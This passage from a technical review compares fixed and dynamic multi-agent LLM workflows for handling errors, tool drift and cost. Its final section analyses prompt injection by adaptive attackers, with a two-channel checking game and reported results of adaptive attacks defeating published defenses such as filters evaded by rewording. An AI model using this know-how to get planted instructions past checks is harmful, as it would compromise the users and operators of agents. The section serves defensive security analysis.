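Zhou and colleagues' experiment also shows where a fixed order itself causes failures. On website-administration tasks, the worker kept requesting pages until it had what it needed. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the researchers compared 110 pairs of runs in the sequential and hierarchical workflows. When a page was lost during browsing, the worker obtained another table of data in 82 of the 110 runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. When the evidence was lost after browsing ended, all 110 runs failed, because the information was still on the website but the workflow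 had moved past the only stage that could fetch it.

A designer can fix this without giving up a static workflow. Zhou and colleagues added a check that rejected damaged evidence and fetched it again, and the sequential workflow's successes rose from 0 to 18 out of 18 runs. When the same fault also damaged the new copy, successes fell back to 0. The check has the same limits as MetaGPT's repair loop.

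A system that can change its plan doesn't necessarily do better. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) catalogued failures from 150 execution traces and used the catalogue to label more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks. Its categories include withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and failing to verify a result. The categories describe what went wrong, which often differs from where the error began. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds that the catalogue came from systems with a shared workspace, and that some of its categories, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context.

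Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors back to their source in 95 failed runs. In the 44 runs with incorrect verification, the original errors were of five kinds, including invented facts, misread observations and corrupted handoffs. Nearly all of the 95 runs came from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent, which aren't fixed pipelines. Magentic-One's orchestrator can revise its plan, and CaptainAgent's manager assembles a team of agents.

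The errors typically entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but agents acted on it in only 7. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by replanning or trying again, but never removed the error completely. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. In ten of the CaptainAgent runs, the manager gave its team a garbled or different task, so the agents, like the later stages in Bu and colleagues' strict pipeline, never saw the real question.

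Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, which excludes any run in which replanning worked, so their study can't show whether flexible systems recover more often than fixed ones. It does show that agents free to replan can still fail if they don't act on the evidence they have. Claude, a language model, did the annotation, and no one has yet checked its agreement with human annotators.

Much of the harm that seems to come from fixed order therefore has other causes. Bu and colleagues kept the order the same and recovered much of the lost accuracy by showing later stages the problem, so that loss came mainly from restricted visibility. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, most of the difference came from the lack of a second path for the evidence. The order itself does harm when recovery requires a step that the template lacks or has already passed. None of these studies compares a fixed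 and a flexible workflow with the same information and the same error, so the size of that harm is unknown.

The Eiffel Tower pipeline could have any of these problems. Suppose the validator misreads the operator's page and passes on a height of 300 meters. The summarizer has the question, but it can't work out the height from the question alone, as it could with an arithmetic problem. Giving it the pages as well might let it correct the figure. If the pages were wrong, only another search would help.

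## What happens when tasks, tools or inputs change

A fixed workflow can fail even if no agent makes a mistake, because the task, a tool or an input may not match what the designer expected. Tasks vary from one question to the next. One user might ask how tall the Eiffel Tower is, and another how many Eiffel Towers, stacked up, would reach the height of Mount Everest, which takes a second search and a division. Tools, data sources and models also change when their owners update them. Inputs can be unexpected within a single run too, such as when a search about the Eiffel Tower returns only pages about Las Vegas.

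These changes become visible at different times. A system can read the question before it starts work and choose a workflow to suit the task. A surprise appears only after the run begins. Drift usually leaves the questions unchanged but affects every run from a certain date onward, so a designer who notices it can fix the template once for all later runs.

### The argument from brittleness

Critics of fixed templates argue that every template encodes assumptions about its tasks, tools and inputs, and that some of these will eventually be false. A static workflow can then respond only through branches that its designer wrote in advance. The critics conclude that a workflow that could change its own structure would do better because it would have more ways to respond.

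Yue and colleagues write that new kinds of task, changes to tools and unanticipated branches can expose "brittle structural assumptions" in a frozen template. But they think a static template is often enough if the work is repetitive, the possible operations are few enough to search, and the designer can reliably score candidate workflows. One of their examples is writing code that unit tests can check.

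Templates encode assumptions. The Eiffel Tower pipeline assumes that one round of searching is enough and that every search result includes the page's text. But an assumption can fail without doing harm. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) introduces a benchmark of changes that might affect an agent's stored procedures, such as moved web addresses, altered data fields and new login methods. The benchmark also includes harmless changes, because a change matters only if the procedure relies on what changed. If the search engine began to report each page's language, the Eiffel Tower script would ignore it.

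During a run, a static workflow can change its path only through branches prepared in advance, but the model inside each stage can still adapt to new inputs. The query writer's instruction doesn't list the permitted questions, so the same agent can write searches about bridges or volcanoes. The designer can also revise the template between runs. Whether a workflow that restructures itself does better than these alternatives depends on the kind of change.

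### Designing a template and generating one

AFlow, the offline search method, produces a single template for a whole set of questions. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?*, describe how it works. The search starts with a workflow that consists of one model call, measures its accuracy on a set of validation questions, and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick one of the existing workflows as a parent.
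2. Ask a model to edit the parent's code, for example by adding a reviewer. The model also receives a record of earlier edits and their effects.
3. Run the new workflow on all the validation questions.
4. Add the edit and its score to the record.

The probability of picking workflow i as the parent is

Pᵢ = λ/t + (1 − λ) × exp(α(Sᵢ − Sₘₐₓ)) / Σⱼ exp(α(Sⱼ − Sₘₐₓ))

where t is the number of workflows so far, Sᵢ is the score of workflow i, and Sₘₐₓ is the best score. The first term gives every workflow some chance, and the second favors those with high scores. Suppose there are two workflows, with scores of 0.8 and 0.6. If λ is 0.2 and α is 10, the better one becomes the parent about 80% of the time. When the search ends, the designer deploys the workflow with the best score, and every later question goes through it.

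After deployment, ScoreFlow uses a trained language model to write a new workflow for each question, then runs that workflow. To train the model, Yue and colleagues first sample workflows, run them and score the results. They then train it on pairs of better and worse workflows, taking into account how far apart the scores are.

Wang and colleagues compared the two methods, using the model Qwen-Plus to run the workflows. They also measured the coverage of several AFlow workflows together. Coverage counts a question as a success if any of the workflows answers it correctly. The figures are percentages:

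| Benchmark | Accuracy of one AFlow workflow | Accuracy of ScoreFlow | Coverage of five AFlow workflows | Coverage of five runs of the best one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 90.30 | 91.48 | 93.87 | 92.45 |
| HumanEval | 99.24 | 98.91 | 100.00 | 99.24 |
| GSM8K | 96.58 | 97.79 | 97.35 | 96.87 |
| MATH | 82.92 | 84.35 | 87.04 | 83.39 |

On MATH, writing a workflow for every question gained only 1.43 percentage points over a single template. AFlow, which uses one template per benchmark, was slightly ahead of ScoreFlow, which writes a workflow for each question, on HotpotQA and MBPP. Across all six benchmarks, AFlow averaged 89.4% and ScoreFlow 89.8%. For questions like these, differences between questions seem to be a weak reason to give up a fixed template.

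Wang and colleagues rely heavily on coverage to argue that a few reusable workflows can replace a separate workflow for each question. Coverage is a generous measure because it counts a question as solved if any attempt is correct. Five random guesses at a four-option multiple-choice question would have a coverage of 76%, but nobody could use them without knowing which guess was right. ScoreFlow had one attempt at each question, so comparing its accuracy with AFlow's coverage over five attempts favors AFlow.

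They also suggest that much of ScoreFlow's advantage could come from random variation between runs, because repeating the best AFlow workflow five times gives similar coverage. The DROP results fit this explanation, but on MATH and GSM8K, ScoreFlow's accuracy with a single attempt was higher than the coverage of five repeated runs.

### Choosing from a bank of workflows

A system can turn coverage into accuracy only if it has a way to choose among workflows. In *FlowBank*, Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2026) built such a system in three stages.

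In the first stage, an AFlow-like search runs for 30 rounds. After seven rounds, it starts to favor parents that solve questions the other workflows miss. Each training question q has the weight

μ(q) = 1 / (1 + number of workflows that solve q)

so a question that nothing has solved counts five times as much as one that four workflows have solved. The researchers then add ScoreFlow to the pool as another option, which means that for some questions the final system may still generate a workflow.

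The second stage looks for the smallest set of workflows that keeps at least 96% of the pool's coverage. The third trains a neural network to predict how well each of these workflows will do on a given question, taking cost into account. For each new question, the system runs the workflow with the highest predicted score.

With GPT-4o mini running the workflows, FlowBank averaged 73.40% over five benchmarks, compared with 70.40% for the better version of AFlow and 69.51% for ScoreFlow. Its average cost was about 15% lower than AFlow's. On MATH, AFlow scored 63.99% and ScoreFlow 62.00%. ScoreFlow scored higher than AFlow in Wang and colleagues' test, so the small difference between them probably depends on the models and settings.

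FlowBank's results also show how far coverage can be from accuracy. The first column is the percentage of MATH questions that a perfect selector would have got right:

| Workflows available on MATH | Perfect selector | Actual selector |
|---|---|---|
| FlowBank's final set | 83.74 | 69.34 |
| The whole pool | 92.04 | 68.11 |

Keeping the whole pool of workflows raised coverage by more than 8 points but lowered accuracy by about 1 point, because the selector had more chances to pick a bad workflow. FlowBank's three-point lead in average accuracy is therefore much better evidence for choosing a workflow per question than any coverage figure.

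Users can also differ in what they want from the same task. *MoFlow* (Lu, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) considers five objectives: accuracy, cost, speed, consistency across runs and robustness to noisy input. AFlow's search keeps one score for each workflow, so a designer who later decides that cost matters more has to search again. MoFlow builds workflows one edit at a time and, at each point in the search, stores the best trade-offs it can reach from there.

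MoFlow chooses between stored workflows by looking up their stored values, without another search or any model calls. Suppose one workflow scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.2 for cheapness, and another scores 0.7 and 0.8. A user who weights accuracy at 0.8 and cheapness at 0.2 should get the first (0.76 against 0.72). With equal weights, the second is better (0.75 against 0.55).

Lu and colleagues compared MoFlow with six other methods on six benchmarks, measuring hypervolume, the volume of possible outcomes that a method's workflows match or beat. MoFlow's average was 10.9% higher than that of the best other method, or 12.8% higher in a version that reuses data from earlier searches. They reran each of the other methods for all eleven sets of weights in the test, whereas MoFlow searched once without seeing those weights. This suggests that offline search can prepare for changes in what users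 want. But MoFlow chooses a workflow based on the user's weights, not the question, so it doesn't help with an unusually hard question.

All these comparisons use fixed benchmarks. FlowBank, for example, learned from a fifth of each benchmark's questions and answered the rest with the same tools and models. Such tests measure how well a method handles variety, but provide almost no evidence of how well it handles changes over time.

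### Changing course during a run

To handle surprises during a run, Xu, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMAS*, built a new workflow at each stage:

1. A planner divides the task into subtasks and picks one to work on.
2. A trained component called the adapter selects agents from a fixed pool of seven, including a web searcher, a web browser and an agent that picks the most common answer. It arranges them in up to three layers.
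3. The agents run, and each layer passes all its outputs to the next.
4. An evaluator judges whether the subtask is complete, and ordinary code records the result and the feedback.
5. The planner moves to the next subtask, tries the same one again, or changes the list of subtasks.

To select agents, the adapter converts the record of the run into a vector and compares it with a vector for each agent's description. Closer matches get higher probabilities. The adapter then draws agents at random until their combined probability reaches a threshold. If three agents have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.7, it might draw the first two and stop. Training makes choices that led to a correct final answer more likely.

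One test question was how long Eliud Kipchoge would take to run the shortest distance between the Earth and the Moon at his marathon pace. EvoMAS used a new workflow for each subtask, first looking up the pace, then the distance, and then calculating the time.

EvoMAS averaged 65.0% across two levels of GAIA and two other sets of difficult questions. G-Designer and MaAS, which generate a workflow before each run, both averaged 34.8%, and AFlow, which uses a fixed template, averaged 22.1%. This order fits the argument from brittleness, since the most flexible system did best and the fixed template did worst. But the test was very small. Two of the four sets had 10 questions each, and the GAIA scores are all multiples of one-ninth or one-fourteenth, which suggests that the two levels had 9 and 14 questions. If so, EvoMAS answered about 27 of 43 questions correctly, and G-Designer and MaAS about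 14 each.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of flexibility. Xu and colleagues gave the other methods the same models and budgets but built them as their original papers describe, so they may not have had the same web tools. EvoMAS itself averaged only 45.0% with a pool of four agents. In a separate experiment, adding only the planner, the evaluator and the record of progress to a fixed workflow raised success rates on both benchmarks tested. Some of EvoMAS's advantage therefore comes from these additions, which a static workflow could also have.

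Other systems change more or less of the workflow than EvoMAS does. AgentConductor (Yue and colleagues) writes a layout of agents for a problem, runs it, and rewrites the layout in response to errors and costs until it succeeds or runs out of budget. *PROGROUTER* (Li, Abdelmoniem and Wang, 2026) focuses on which backbone model should fill each role. It estimates how much progress each model would make at the current step and weighs that against time and cost. It can bring in a stronger model when the work stalls and use a cheaper one near the end.

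*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested how well single agents respond to changes during a run. The agents played a grid game in which they had to collect keys and leave through a door. Conditions could change every 25 steps, and the game could move the agent to another square every 50 steps. At step 100, the agent's movements became less reliable. The agents could adjust their plans after every move, yet GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash won only 22% to 50% of games, depending on the model and grid size.

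These models are no longer the strongest available. Besides the changes, the game had hidden rules and unreliable observations, so the win rates don't measure the effect of change alone. Winning games took an average of 23 to 85 steps, so many of them probably ended before the agent's movements became less reliable at step 100.

Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, compared fixed and flexible control more directly. They wrote fixed workflows by hand for 19 tasks, then gave the same tools to an agent that chose each action after seeing the result of the last. The model was DeepSeek-V3.1 throughout. Kumar and colleagues report that the fixed workflows were generally cheaper and more accurate, but the results vary considerably by task:

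| Task | Accuracy, fixed | Accuracy, flexible | Cost per 100 questions, fixed | Cost per 100 questions, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about financial reports (FinQA) | 75% | 32% | $0.12 | $0.95 |
| Work with medical records (MedAgentBench) | 87% | 69% | $0.64 | $0.65 |
| Understanding dates | 84% | 93% | $0.28 | $0.99 |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 63% | 72% | $0.21 | $0.54 |

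A single call without tools scored 93% on the penguin questions, higher than either design. The researchers had also refined the fixed workflows on development questions, so part of the workflows' advantage reflects human effort. Even so, their large lead on FinQA contradicts the claim that a system free to choose its next step will generally do better.

### A search tool that changes its output

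Drift can be harder to handle than it looks. Suppose the Eiffel Tower script expects each search result to have the fields "text", "url" and "date", and the search engine's owner renames "text" to "content".

The plain pipeline looks for "text" and finds nothing. It then either stops with an error or sends three blank pages to the validator, depending on how the designer wrote the script. If it sends the pages, the validator rejects them and the summarizer writes a sentence from an empty list. A prepared retry doesn't help, because the second search returns results in the same new format. Retries are useful for temporary faults, such as a dropped connection.

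A more useful branch would check that every result contains some text. If one doesn't, the script would send the raw result to a model, explain what is missing and ask for the three fields. The designer doesn't have to predict which field will change, so one branch covers many possible changes. A simpler option is to skip the code that extracts the text, which is the brittle part in this example, and give the validator the raw results, since a language model can usually read a page whatever the field is called.

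Systems that choose or generate a workflow before the run may do no better than the plain pipeline. FlowBank's selector bases its choice on the question, and the question about the Eiffel Tower hasn't changed. Until someone retrained it, the selector would pick the same workflow, even if the bank contained another that used a different search engine. ScoreFlow's generator has the same weakness because it learned from workflows that worked with the old format. A generator could write code for the new format if it received up-to-date documentation with each question.

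A workflow that can edit itself during the run is more likely to recover, because it can react to the blank pages. It could add a stage that examines the raw results or switch to another tool. EvoMAS could switch from its web searcher to its web browser, but it couldn't create a new kind of agent, because its agent pool is fixed. Unless the system saves its repair, it has to repeat it for every later question, whereas a programmer could change one word in the script.

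Suppose instead that the "date" field keeps its name but changes its meaning, from the day someone published the page to the day the search engine last visited it. The travel guide from 2019 now appears to be from this week. The prepared check passes because every field is present, but the validator has two apparently current pages, one giving 324 meters and the other 330. A flexible workflow might investigate the disagreement, and so might a static one with a branch for conflicting figures. If the operator's page were missing from the results, there would be no conflict for either workflow to detect.

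### Tests with altered tools

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, tested a related kind of drift, changing the information a model receives about its tools but not how the tools work. They renamed parameters, added outdated examples to descriptions, and listed extra tools that resembled the right one. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to write a single correct tool call for each of 500 requests, 300 from the DICE-Bench benchmark and 200 from BFCL.

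The researchers compared several ways of responding to the changes:

| Response | DICE-Bench | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 59.0% |
| Make the same request again | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| Tell the model its call was invalid and list the tools | 75.3% | 62.5% |
| Check the call and report the specific errors | 81.3% | 79.5% |

In the most successful version, ordinary code checks the tool's name, the required fields and the structure of the call. If the model hasn't named a tool, the system prompts it to choose one. The model then receives the request, the tool's description, its invalid call and a list of errors, and has one chance to correct the call. These steps are fixed in advance, so they could be part of a static workflow. They increase token use by 33% on DICE-Bench and 47% on BFCL.

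In the main runs, the changes broke 22 calls on DICE-Bench and 45 on BFCL that the model had previously got right. The repair step recovered 19 of the 22 and 33 of the 45, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues found no case where it broke a correct call. Some of the overall improvement came from fixing calls that the model had got wrong even before the changes.

This result suggests that a prepared branch can handle failures beyond the exact one its designer had in mind, and that the model can adapt to some changes by itself. In a separate test on DICE-Bench, extra tools caused most of the damage, while renamed parameters and outdated descriptions did less harm on their own. The model may be able to adapt to renamed parameters because it reads the current names with every request.

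The changes were artificial, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared them with 11 real changes to the services Notion and Stripe. Six matched the test's altered descriptions or parameters, three resembled its addition of similar tools, and two were larger reorganizations that it didn't cover. The test also didn't change what tools return, as in the Eiffel Tower example, and it involved single calls. It therefore doesn't show whether a dynamic workflow would have recovered more than the fixed repair step did.

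Many changes produce an obvious error. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test environment in which the command "Go" is renamed "NavigateTo", and an agent that uses the old name gets an invalid-format message. Changes that produce plausible results are harder to catch. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment in which Kraishan found that agents flag plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. The changed meaning of "date" is a fault of this kind, and the ability to restructure is of little use if the system hasn't detected it.

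Flexible systems can also carry old assumptions from one run to the next. Some agents save successful tool calls for reuse. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) notes that these records become invalid when a tool's interface changes, and that few systems track versions or check saved calls against the current format. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's *Accepted but Wrong* found that replacement tools written by agents can pass checks during a session but do worse on separate tests. For example, a new parser might work on the pages used to check it but fail on later ones.

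Yue and colleagues note that controlled tests of drift are rare and very few papers report how much it takes to restore performance afterward. Dynamic workflows plausibly cope better with drift when it causes errors they can detect, but there is much less evidence for this than for the claims about variety.

### Repairing the template between runs

A designer who learns of a change can edit the template by hand, and a model can do some of this work. Kumar and colleagues describe a procedure in which a strong model receives the workflow's code, a sample of failed cases, a summary of how each part performed, and the history of earlier edits, then proposes a new version. The system tests this version and keeps it if accuracy on the training questions improves, or if that accuracy stays the same and accuracy on a second set of questions improves. The procedure stops after a fixed number of rounds,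 or after five consecutive rounds without progress.

Kumar and colleagues used this procedure to improve workflows, not to recover from drift. It could be used for recovery if the training questions included recent failures, but someone would have to notice those failures and supply correct answers.

They also have a method for replacing a model call with ordinary code, which is cheaper but may be more brittle. A model writes several candidate functions from recorded inputs and outputs, and the system keeps the best one if it rarely gives wrong answers on separate test cases. If the function returns no answer, the workflow falls back on the original model call. In the Eiffel Tower pipeline, a function of this kind could extract the text while the format stayed the same and pass unfamiliar results to a model. The fallback wouldn't help if the function returned the wrong text instead of no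 answer.

Companies seem to prefer static workflows. Kumar and colleagues cite a study which found that commercial agent systems usually follow a workflow written by hand instead of letting a model choose each action. The companies cared about simplicity and predictable costs. Claude Code, by contrast, writes scripts for individual tasks.

### When a search pays for itself

Designing a template by search costs a lot at the start, while generating a workflow adds a smaller cost to every question. Wang and colleagues estimate that AFlow's search used between 1 million and 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. If S is the cost of the search and g the cost of generating one workflow, the two methods cost the same after

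n = S/g

questions. With an illustrative 5,000 tokens per generated workflow, the search pays for itself after 200 questions at the low end and 20,000 at the high end. For MATH, where the search used 30.6 million tokens, the figure is 6,120.

A search that uses fewer tokens breaks even after fewer questions. AFlow spends most of its tokens running every candidate on all the validation questions, although in Wang and colleagues' tests accuracy soon stopped improving much. Their method, SCALE, runs a few candidates in full and then asks the model that designs the workflows to predict how well each new one will do. It corrects the prediction by running the candidate on 1% to 3% of the questions. On MATH, SCALE used 7.04 million tokens and scored 81.70%, 1.22 points below AFlow. At 5,000 tokens per generated workflow, SCALE would break even after about 1,400 questions.

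The simple formula leaves out the cost of training a generator and any difference in the cost of running the workflows. If T is the training cost, and r(fixed) and r(generated) are the average costs of running each kind of workflow on one question, the break-even point is

n = (S − T) / (g + r(generated) − r(fixed))

Training can remove the generator's initial advantage. On MATH, ScoreFlow used 40.3 million tokens for training, validation and writing workflows for the test questions, more than AFlow used for its entire search. ScoreFlow also used more tokens on DROP and GSM8K, but fewer on HotpotQA and HumanEval. T is zero for a general-purpose model that writes workflows without special training.

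A generator could save tokens when its workflows run, because it might write a very short one for an easy question. If its workflows saved an average of 2,000 tokens each, the generator would use 3,000 extra tokens per question instead of 5,000, and it would take about 33,000 questions instead of 20,000 to make up for a search that used 100 million tokens. If the average saving were more than 5,000 tokens, a generator that needed no training would always use fewer tokens overall.

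Drift limits the time in which a template can recover its cost. A service that answers 500 questions a day would take about 12 days to reach the break-even point of 6,120 questions. If its tools changed every week in ways that required a new search, generating a workflow for each question would cost less. Most changes probably don't require a new search. After the search engine renamed its "text" field, for example, a programmer could correct the script and keep the rest of the template.

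## What an adaptive adversary gains from a fixed workflow

An attacker looks for the change that does a pipeline the most damage, whereas any damage from a search engine renaming a data field is accidental. Li and Zhu expect static workflows to do badly in fields where deception is normal, so their case against these workflows depends largely on attackers.

### Faults, fixed attacks and adaptive adversaries

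A false height could reach the Eiffel Tower pipeline in several ways. The tower's operator might mistype a figure on its website, which is a random fault. Someone might publish a page with a false height and leave it there, which is a fixed attack. Or that person might keep asking the pipeline how tall the tower is and revise the page until the false figure appears in the answer. This makes them an adaptive adversary, an attacker who changes the attack based on how the system responds.

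Much of the research on adaptive attackers concerns prompt injection, in which someone plants text in data an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers by what they observe. A static attacker writes the text before the run without trying it on the target, while an adaptive attacker tries it, sees what the system does and revises it.

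Researchers make different assumptions about what an attacker knows. The attacker assumed by He and colleagues knows all the technical details of the defense except secret credentials. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) also assume that the attacker knows the design, a convention in security research that goes back to 1883, and they give it plenty of computing power. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker that doesn't know which defense is running or what the user has asked for, and learns only how often an attack succeeded.

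| Source of the false input | Knowledge of the workflow | Feedback from the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Random fault | None | None |
| Fixed attack | Anything from none to the full design | None |
| Adaptive adversary | Anything from a general idea of common defenses to the full design | At least the number of successes |

Suppose a false input can enter a workflow at several points, and one that enters at point i spoils the answer with probability hᵢ. If random faults enter at point i with probability wᵢ, they spoil the answer at the average rate

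Σ wᵢhᵢ

An attacker who knows these probabilities and can reach every point will choose the worst one, which raises the rate to

max hᵢ

A workflow that copes well with random faults can therefore still cope badly with an attacker. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, for example, the second path for evidence helped only while the faults left it undamaged, and an attacker who could reach both paths would corrupt both.

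A deliberate falsehood can also push the answer in a chosen direction. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents make yes-or-no predictions about people, and replaced some of the answers with gender-biased ones. As a control, they substituted random answers. With Qwen3-8B, both kinds of substitution changed many later decisions, but only the biased answers consistently moved them toward the bias.

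### Whether a deployed workflow plays only once

Li and Zhu describe types of workflow using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They compare static workflows to one-shot games, in which everyone chooses once without seeing the others' choices. They compare sequential workflows to Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower responds, and closed-loop workflows to repeated games, in which players can react to what happened in earlier rounds.

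The players in this account are mostly the workflow's own agents. One of Li and Zhu's examples is PenHeal, in which one agent searches a computer system for weaknesses and another chooses repairs within a budget. They call the repairing agent the leader, although it acts after seeing what the other agent has found, as a follower normally would. A model of how agents coordinate doesn't directly show how their workflow will fare against an outside adversary.

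If the attacker is a player, a static workflow is a repeated game in which one player never changes strategy, rather than a one-shot game. Anyone can ask a public Eiffel Tower service the same question a hundred times and compare the answers. The situation also resembles a Stackelberg game, because the designer commits to a template by deploying it and the attacker responds afterward. Li and Zhu themselves treat the contest between malware and its detectors as a repeated game, in which defenders retrain the detectors and attackers adapt again. A designer who revises a static template between runs is in the same kind of contest, at a slower pace.

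The one-shot model fits if an attacker has only one attempt and cannot learn the template beforehand. A private pipeline that reads each document once might qualify, but its template is hard to keep secret. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) describes how outsiders can infer a system's roles and connections through its public interface, and *Illusion* (2026) proposes a way to disguise the connections without changing how the system behaves. If the template is public, as MetaGPT's is, an attacker could practice on a copy.

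### A game with two channels

Suppose a pipeline reads web pages and documents that users upload, and can afford to check only one of these channels on each run. An attack succeeds 10% of the time on a checked channel and 80% of the time on an unchecked one:

| Channel checked | Attack through web pages | Attack through documents |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 10% | 80% |
| Documents | 80% | 10% |
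| Both | 10% | 10% |

If the pipeline always checks web pages and the attacker knows it, the attack comes through the documents and succeeds 80% of the time.

Now suppose the pipeline picks a channel at random on each run, checking web pages with probability q. The attacker's chances are

through web pages: 0.1q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.7q

through documents: 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.7q

The attacker uses whichever channel is more likely to succeed, so the designer should make the two channels equally likely to succeed by setting q to 0.5. The attack then succeeds 45% of the time. Any other value of q is worse for the designer. If q is 0.7, for example, an attack through documents succeeds 59% of the time.

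Replacing a known fixed check with a random one lowers the attacker's chance of success from 80% to 45%, and checking both channels lowers it to 10%. The harm comes from predictability and limited checking. A designer can fix both within a static workflow, because the template can include a random choice or a check of both channels.

A fixed choice does no extra harm on the first attempt if the attacker doesn't know it. Someone who guesses which channel is unchecked also succeeds 45% of the time. But a failure then provides information. Before the attempt, the attacker thinks each channel is equally likely to be the checked one. After failing, the probability that the chosen channel was checked is

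(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 9/11

When the pipeline's choice is fixed, each failure helps an adaptive adversary aim the next attack. After a first failure, the attacker switches channels, and the second attempt succeeds 67% of the time. If the pipeline makes a fresh random choice on each run, the attacker learns nothing about the next run from a failure, and the second attempt still has a 45% chance of success.

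Randomizing is much less useful if the adversary can attack both channels at once. One of them is always unchecked, so at least one attack succeeds 82% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.2), whether the pipeline's choice is fixed or random. If the pipeline checked both channels, the figure would be 19%.

It also provides little protection against an attacker who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once, which Li and Zhu consider a basic advantage of attackers over defenders. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises as follows:

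| Attempts | Known fixed check | Random check | Both channels checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 45% | 10% |
| 3 | 99% | 83% | 27% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 65% |

Limiting the number of attempts, or blocking users whose attacks are detected, would therefore be a valuable addition to random checks. Ordinary code can enforce either rule.

*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) describes a defense that randomizes the otherwise fixed way a program combines its instructions with outside text before a model reads them, so an attacker cannot rely on a known arrangement. The paper reports that this stopped more than 98% of attacks.

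### Repeated attempts on real systems

Real attempts are not independent. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 tested prompt injection while the model operated a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Independent attempts would have reached 78.6% after only about eight tries. Attacks evidently succeed much more easily in some situations than in others, so the table for the two-channel game probably overstates what an attacker gains by trying repeatedly.

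In a constrained coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts, even without safeguards. Willison (2026) discusses about 6,000 attempts on a single public agent, all of which failed. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. Willison thinks that training models to resist injection is making these attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated method might still succeed.

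Being able to probe a fixed system therefore doesn't guarantee that an attacker will find a way in, because the system may have no weakness within the attacker's reach.

### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

In the two-channel game, the success rate on a checked channel is fixed at 10%. An adaptive adversary can raise that rate too, by finding attacks that the check doesn't detect. Experiments on defenses against prompt injection show how much this matters. Most of these experiments use single agents, but a filter that screens what an agent reads does the same job as a verification gate in a pipeline.

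Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses, choosing for each the method they thought most likely to work. Attack success rates had been near zero for most of the defenses in their original evaluations, but exceeded 90% for most of them under these adaptive attacks. One defense marks which text in the prompt to trust, and another repeats the user's request after the outside text. Fixed attacks had succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time. People also broke both in a competition with over 500 participants.

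These are worst-case results from well-resourced attackers. Ma and colleagues gave their attacker only six rounds of feedback and tested ten defenses. With GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, fixed attacks never got past the PIGuard filter, but adaptive ones succeeded 28.0% of the time. Against DataFilter, another filter, fixed attacks succeeded 12.6% of the time and adaptive ones 33.4%. When the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, adaptive attacks succeeded against PIGuard only 4.6% of the time. Several defenses that restrict what the agent can do, instead of trying to recognize malicious text, resisted attacks better.

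Adaptive attacks also succeeded much less often when the user specified the task precisely. With PIGuard and GPT-4o mini, the success rate was 17.3% when the user stated the action and all its details, and 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to outside data, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. This suggests that predefined roles could help, since a stage with one narrow job is more like the precise request than the open one, although Ma and colleagues didn't test pipelines.

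He et al. compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defenses and an undefended model, using the strongest attack of each kind. On the small model Qwen3-4B, fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and adaptive ones 41.8%. The gap averaged 15.8 percentage points across two models.

This comparison has a serious flaw. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, which the researchers had selected because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. Some of the gap may therefore come from easier cases. The averages over all attacks, also for Qwen3-4B, are more revealing:

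| Defense | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Spotlighting (marks text from outside) | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| PIGuard (filters text) | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MetaSecAlign (trains the model to ignore planted instructions) | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| RETA (trains the model to check actions against the user's request) | 2.9% | 2.9% |

Without a defense, the two kinds of attack succeeded about equally often, so the selection of cases is unlikely to explain all of the rise in attack success against PIGuard, from 3.3% to 33.8%. PIGuard was no better than no defense against adaptive attacks. The filter had learned to recognize known attacks, so attackers could evade it by rewording theirs.

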